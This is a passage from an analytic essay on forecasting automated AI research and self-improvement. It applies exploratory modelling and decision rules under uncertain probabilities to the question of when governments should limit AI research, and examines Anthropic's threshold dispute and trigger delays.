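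Differences in definition don't fully explain why forecasts disagree. Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will usually also expect it to master the remaining occupations within a few years, because it could speed up the research needed to do so. Someone whose median date for AI mastering all occupations is 2050 probably doubts either that such a researcher is close or that it would help much outside its own field. A survey that asked every forecaster for both dates, and for the time between them, would show which of these doubts they hold.

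### Who has been right so far

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, as did Todd by his own account. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Todd suggests that when they promised something within six months, the best guess was that it would take six to 18 months.

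This is a reason to discount the panel's 2050 forecast somewhat, but the record covers only one period, in which progress was fast. Anyone who always predicts fast progress will do well in such a period, but might do badly if computing power stopped growing. Success at predicting test scores also may not carry over to predicting when AI can do a whole job.

In March 2025 Anthropic told the American government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027, which is about now. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make this forecast checkable and was sceptical of it. A supporter and a critic could still disagree about whether the same systems meet the definition, because AI systems now prove theorems that defeated the best mathematicians, yet fail at some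 debugging that experienced researchers finish within days.

The forecasts for 2027 will be easier to score, though a year without drastic change would not refute them. Mowshowitz says in *AI #194* that people who gave such change a real chance should then lose some credibility. He compares them to the election forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016 when others thought Hillary Clinton almost certain to win, and says they should lose about as much credibility as Silver would have lost if Clinton had won. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and another gives 10 per cent. If it doesn't arrive, the evidence favours the second forecaster by 2.25 to 1 (90 per cent against 40). If it does, the evidence favours the first by 6 to 1. Neither ratio would apply if companies deliberately slowed down during the year, because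 the first forecaster might have assumed that they wouldn't.

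## Predicting and deciding without agreed probabilities

A government that has to write rules for automated AI research this winter must do so before anyone knows which forecast for 2027 is right. Averaging the forecasts won't help much, because the forecasters disagree about the model as well as the numbers. Planners in fields such as water supply and climate policy have faced the same problem for decades and have methods that don't require an agreed probability. They use some of these methods to find predictions that hold under every plausible model, and others to find policies that do tolerably well under all of them.

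### Twelve worlds

Bankes (1993), in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, distinguished two uses of a computer model. Engineers who understand a system well can put everything they know into one model and use it as a substitute for the system. When nobody understands the system well enough, Bankes recommended *exploratory modelling*, in which the analyst runs many models that are all consistent with the evidence and looks for claims that hold in every run. Those claims don't depend on which run is closest to reality.

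Davidson and Houlden's simulation is easy to use in this way. Instead of drawing the inputs at random, we can fix *r* at 0.7, 1.2 or 2 and set the ceiling at either end of their range, 6 or 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace. We also vary whether AI labour can replace compute. If it can, software progress becomes eight times as fast when AI takes over research, and every later gain in AI labour helps too. If it can't, we assume that AI labour at most doubles the pace, after which progress slows as ideas get harder to find. These choices give twelve worlds, all with the other settings at their middle values and a fixed stock of chips.

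| *r* | Can labour replace compute? | Ceiling | Software doublings in first year | Self-sustaining acceleration | Ten years of progress in first year | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Yes | Low | 13 | No | No | 6 months |
| 0.7 | Yes | High | 15 | No | No | 6 months |
| 1.2 | Yes | Low | 27 | For 8 doublings | No | 3 months |
| 1.2 | Yes | High | 42 | For 21 doublings | No | 3 months |
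| 2 | Yes | Low | 44 | For 24 doublings | No | 2.5 months |
| 2 | Yes | High | 108 | For 64 doublings | Yes | 2.5 months |
| 0.7 | No | Either | 4.4 | No | No | 7 to 8 years |
| 1.2 | No | Either | 5.3 | No | No | Just over 3 years |
| 2 | No | Either | 6.0 | No | No | About 2 years |

Davidson and Houlden assume that software doubled four times a year before the takeover, so progress speeds up in all twelve worlds, though barely noticeably in the slowest. The acceleration sustains itself for a while in four worlds. Only one of the twelve worlds has ten years of progress (80 doublings) in the first year. The probability of that outcome isn't necessarily one in twelve, because the count depends on which worlds the analyst chose to include.

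No predicted date passes the test. For example, a prediction that software will be 1,000 times as efficient by the end of 2030 comes true in eight of the twelve worlds if AI takes over research at the start of 2028. It fails in all twelve if AI takes over research in 2040, Erdil's median date for full automation.

The next step is to look for assumptions under which the remaining claims fail. If compute is such a tight constraint that unlimited labour speeds up research by only 8 per cent, software doubles about three times in the first year when *r* is 0.7, which is slower than before. So even the claim of some speed-up holds only if a shortage of chips doesn't already limit nearly all research. The claim about ten years of progress in one year is more fragile. In the one world where it holds, software doubles in under five hours at its fastest. If no doubling can take less than a week,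 progress in that world falls to about six years.

A "no" in the table also applies only while the stock of chips is fixed. If progress fades in the first year, it could still accelerate later as revenue pays for more chips.

Evidence can remove some models from the set. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted several candidate curves to each of four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. This penalises curves that match the past only because they are flexible, but it can't distinguish between curves that nearly coincide over the test period. METR's finding suggests that software progress at Anthropic has roughly tripled, which is more than the last three rows allow. This doesn't eliminate those rows, because they assume that research compute is fixed and Anthropic's was growing.

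### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Exploratory modelling shows what might happen, but someone still has to choose a policy. The usual rule is to give each outcome a probability and pick the policy with the best average result. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a case where sensible people don't follow this rule. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both choices, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely.

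One explanation is that people keep a range of probabilities, which philosophers call *imprecise probabilities*. The chance of drawing black from the urn could be anything from zero to two thirds. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) gives a rule for choosing with such a range. You calculate each option's expected value under every probability in the range, then choose the option whose lowest value is highest. This *maxmin* rule reproduces both of Ellsberg's choices. The lowest chance of winning is one in three for red and zero for black, so the rule picks red. It is two in three for "black or yellow" and one in three for "red or yellow", so the rule picks "black or yellow".

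A forecaster of AI self-improvement is in a similar position. The three ways of spreading probability evenly gave chances from 32 to 81 per cent that *r* is above 1, and a forecaster with no reason to prefer one of them could keep the whole range.

Suppose a government is considering strict limits on automated AI research. It can wait for proof of an intelligence explosion before imposing the limits, impose them now, or prepare them and put them into force when a measured speed-up passes a set level. The losses in this table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic, and the regrets are in brackets.

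| Policy | Progress fades | Gradual acceleration | Abrupt acceleration | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for proof | 0 (0) | 60 (50) | 100 (70) | 100 | 70 |
| Act now | 20 (20) | 20 (10) | 30 (0) | 30 | 20 |
| Act on a trigger | 5 (5) | 10 (0) | 70 (40) | 70 | 40 |

Acting now gives up some benefits of AI needlessly if progress was going to fade anyway. Waiting for a trigger before acting gives up little in that case and works well if acceleration is gradual, but the response comes too late if acceleration is abrupt.

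Suppose the government thinks the chance of abrupt acceleration is between 5 and 40 per cent and splits the remaining probability evenly between the other two worlds. At 40 per cent, the expected loss is 58 for waiting, 24 for acting now and 32.5 for the trigger. These are each policy's largest expected losses within the range, so under the maxmin rule the government would act now. If the range ended at 20 per cent instead, the largest expected loss would be 22 for acting now and 20 for the trigger, and the government would choose the trigger.

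### Regret

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested another rule in 1951. *Regret* is how much worse a policy turns out than the best one available in the same world, and the *minimax regret* rule picks the policy whose maximum regret is smallest. It needs no probabilities. In the gradual world, the trigger loses 10 and waiting loses 60, so waiting has a regret of 50. Acting now has the smallest maximum regret across the three worlds, at 20.

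Regret is often a fairer basis than loss because it excludes harm that no policy could have prevented. But Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954 that adding a bad option can change which of the other options has the smallest maximum regret. Suppose there is a fourth policy, to speed up automation as much as possible, that loses nothing if progress fades, gains 25 in the gradual world and loses 200 in the abrupt one. The rule would never choose it, since its regret in the abrupt world is 170. But its gain in the gradual world raises the regret of acting now in that world from 10 to 45, while the trigger's largest regret stays at 40, so the rule switches from acting now to the trigger.

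### Two objections

Bayesians, who hold that a rational person has a single probability for everything, reply that people who refuse to state a probability still act as if they had one. With the losses above, the trigger does better than acting now only if the chance of abrupt acceleration is below about 24 per cent. Someone who chooses to act now therefore acts as if the chance were higher than that, and might as well say so and defend the number.

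In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga gave an example of what can go wrong. One bet loses $10 if a claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. A second bet wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever happens. But if the probabilities you give the claim range from 10 to 80 per cent, the maxmin rule rejects each bet when you consider it alone. You would avoid the mistake if you knew both were coming, but policymakers often face decisions one at a time.

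The second objection is that the answer depends on which worst case is included. In the example, it depended on whether the range ended at 20 or 40 per cent, and the upper end is the part of the range people know least about. Opponents of a policy can also add a worst case. Suppose that in a fourth world, early limits give the lead to a reckless developer, so that acting now loses 120, the trigger loses 90 and waiting loses 80. If the rule compares each option's largest loss across all four worlds, its result changes from acting now to the trigger.

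Both objections are sound, but the methods are still useful. A government has to justify its choice to people who disagree about the probabilities, and they can more easily agree on a policy that does tolerably well under all their estimates. Calculating the probability at which the best choice switches is useful to both camps. Two officials who put the chance of abrupt acceleration at 30 and 60 per cent don't need to settle their disagreement, because given these losses both should act now.

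### Looking for the way a plan fails

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) set out *robust decision making*, which combines exploratory modelling with regret. The analyst proposes a policy and runs it in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures. A computer then searches the failures for a few conditions that most of them share, such as high costs together with slow innovation. The analyst changes the policy to cope with those conditions and repeats the search. Decision makers who adopt the resulting policy are betting that the conditions under which it still fails will not occur.

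Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century. Each fixed policy they tested did badly in some futures. A policy that set a near-term goal for reducing pollution, but relaxed it if the cost proved too high, did well in many more futures.

That result favours policies that respond to evidence, such as a trigger for AI research. A trigger can fail in at least three ways. People might be unable to agree that it has fired, it might fire for a reason unrelated to self-improvement, or it might fire correctly but too late. All three problems have already appeared in practice.

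### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI speeding up AI research, which Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes as the point where AI makes two years of progress happen in one. By then, the company plans to have made its AI much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an update to the threshold among its changes to the policy. In May, METR had objected that the company's earlier argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before research is fully automated, which a threshold set at full automation would miss.

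In August the company put the speed-up at less than two. Brinsa reports that METR, whose own calculation gave 1.97, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* compares two versions of the documents Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing. Anthropic warned in the 2 November version that it might be approaching the threshold, but treated the threshold as met in the 10 November version. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company based this on how fast it was progressing overall and how capable it thought its next models would be, not on the behaviour of the models it already had. Its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, and called the assessment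 uncertain.

Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. Playtech explains that the policy covers a doubling that specialists observe or expect. Counting expectations makes the trigger faster, which is valuable, but also harder for outsiders to check, since the expectations come from people with access to unpublished data.

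Outside observers also disagree. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, who concluded from her colleagues' report and the text of the policy that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. By Rodriguez's account, Toby Ord read the same test scores differently. He argued that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, that such runs usually bring a one-off jump, and that after allowing for this jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, answered that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left unredacted. Both points could be right, and in that case outsiders can't settle the question because they can't see the redacted evidence.

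The answer also depends on whether the threshold applies to total progress or only to AI's contribution. If progress doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone made it 1.8 times as fast, so total progress would reach the threshold but AI's contribution would fall short.

A trigger based on total progress is easier to measure but can give false alarms. The acceleration that Epoch AI traced to reasoning models, for example, could have happened without much help from AI. Even when AI is clearly involved, people disagree about what its involvement means. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes some observers who see the use of AI in research as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, and others who compare it to replacing paper with spreadsheets.

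A threshold of two is meant for deciding when to act, which doesn't require settling whether the speed-up is 1.9 or 2.1. Suppose acting too late is four times as bad as acting needlessly. Then action is justified once the chance of having crossed the threshold reaches 20 per cent, where the expected harms of waiting and acting are equal. A best estimate just below two implies a chance of almost half, so the private estimate in Anthropic's August report was already enough to justify acting by this standard. Someone who thinks acting needlessly is the worse mistake would wait for stronger evidence, but should say so when setting the threshold, before the data arrive.

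### Can a trigger fire in time?

METR's report on Anthropic appeared nearly three months after the assessment began. If the pace of progress was still rising, the true figure was higher by the time anyone read the published one. After that, somebody has to decide what to do and do it. If the delay from measurement to publication is *M*, the delay from publication to effective limits is *R*, and the pace doubles every *D* months, then a trigger set at 2 takes effect when the pace has reached

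2 × 2^((M + R)/D)

The table uses three months for *M* and an illustrative six months for *R*.

| Time for the pace to double | Pace when the result appears | Pace when limits take effect |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 12 months | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 3 months | 4 | 16 |
| 1 month | 16 | More than 1,000 |

The relevant doubling time is how long the pace of progress takes to double, not how long algorithmic efficiency takes. If efficiency keeps doubling every three months, the pace is constant and a slow trigger does no harm.

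METR estimates that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in about a year, so the second row may be closest to the present. The pace could rise faster after full automation. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, or double every five or six months on average. In the world with an *r* of 2, replaceable compute and a high ceiling, the pace first doubles in about two months, then doubles again in one.

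The initial jump could make a trigger act too late, even if no self-sustaining acceleration follows. Six of the twelve worlds begin with an eightfold speed-up. If AI took over research within a few weeks, the pace would already be eight times its old level when a report arrived that it had doubled. With an *r* of 0.7, progress would by then be slowing, and the limits would take effect after the fastest period was over.

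The formula ignores the time needed to confirm that a rise is real. METR dates Anthropic's faster trend from October 2025. About half a year later, after the release of Claude Mythos Preview, Todd still judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was "too early to tell". He was right to be cautious after one unusually good model. But a trigger that requires a sustained doubling has to wait for several more models, and the faster the pace is rising, the more the danger can grow during that wait.

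Lowering the trigger helps only up to a point. If the pace doubles every 12 months and the total delay is nine months, the trigger must fire at a factor of about 1.2 for limits to take effect at a factor of two. METR's range ran from 1.3 to 3, so existing measurements could easily miss a rise of 20 per cent or show one that hadn't happened. If the total delay is longer than one doubling time, no trigger based on the pace can work, because it would have to fire before the pace began to rise. The only choices then are to act before there is evidence or to act late.

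### Earlier signals and slower growth

One response is to track indicators that change before the pace of progress does. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to report a standard set of them. Indicators of how likely an explosion is would cover each bottleneck and the data needed to estimate *r*, including spending on compute for AI researchers. Indicators of its onset would include the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Companies would also disclose how they decide to use AI systems more widely internally, how people supervise those systems, and any incidents.

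Some of these indicators could give earlier warning than others. A company's finance department knows each month how much compute AI researchers are using, whereas a rise in algorithmic efficiency can be seen only after someone has trained and tested better models. But the early indicators are less specific. Spending on AI researchers could rise sharply without producing anything if chips for experiments were the constraint. A reasonable design would use an early indicator to trigger preparations and require a later one before the most expensive limits take effect.

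Preparing in advance shortens the second delay. Chan and colleagues point out that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so governments would have to create them beforehand and activate them as evidence arrived. Their list includes ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres, networks cut off from the internet for testing automated researchers, and methods to verify that companies and countries keep to an agreement. Eth and Davidson's Forethought paper similarly recommends establishing robust technical safeguards before automating AI research. If those safeguards existed and *R* fell from six months to one, a pace that doubles every six months would reach 3.2 instead of 5.7 before limits took effect.

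Chan and colleagues also propose limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period, which would slow the growth that the trigger is meant to detect. With a total delay of nine months, keeping the pace no more than 50 per cent above the trigger level requires a doubling time of at least 15 months. Cutting the delay to four months would allow a doubling time of seven months. The limit could therefore be loosened as measurement improved, which would give companies a reason to make measurement easier.

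Such a limit would need a measure of capability that everyone accepts and companies can't easily manipulate, and the dispute over Anthropic's threshold suggests how hard that would be. It would also delay medical and other benefits if progress was never going to explode. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except one it favoured. They suggest applying the strongest requirements to companies whose AI systems are at the frontier of research ability or exceed some meaningful level of it.

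Anthropic has not yet announced any limit in response to its own trigger. Rodriguez reported that after the filing of 10 November, the company said only that it was evaluating the implications. Time spent deciding how to respond to a trigger counts towards *R*, as does the time needed to carry out the decision.
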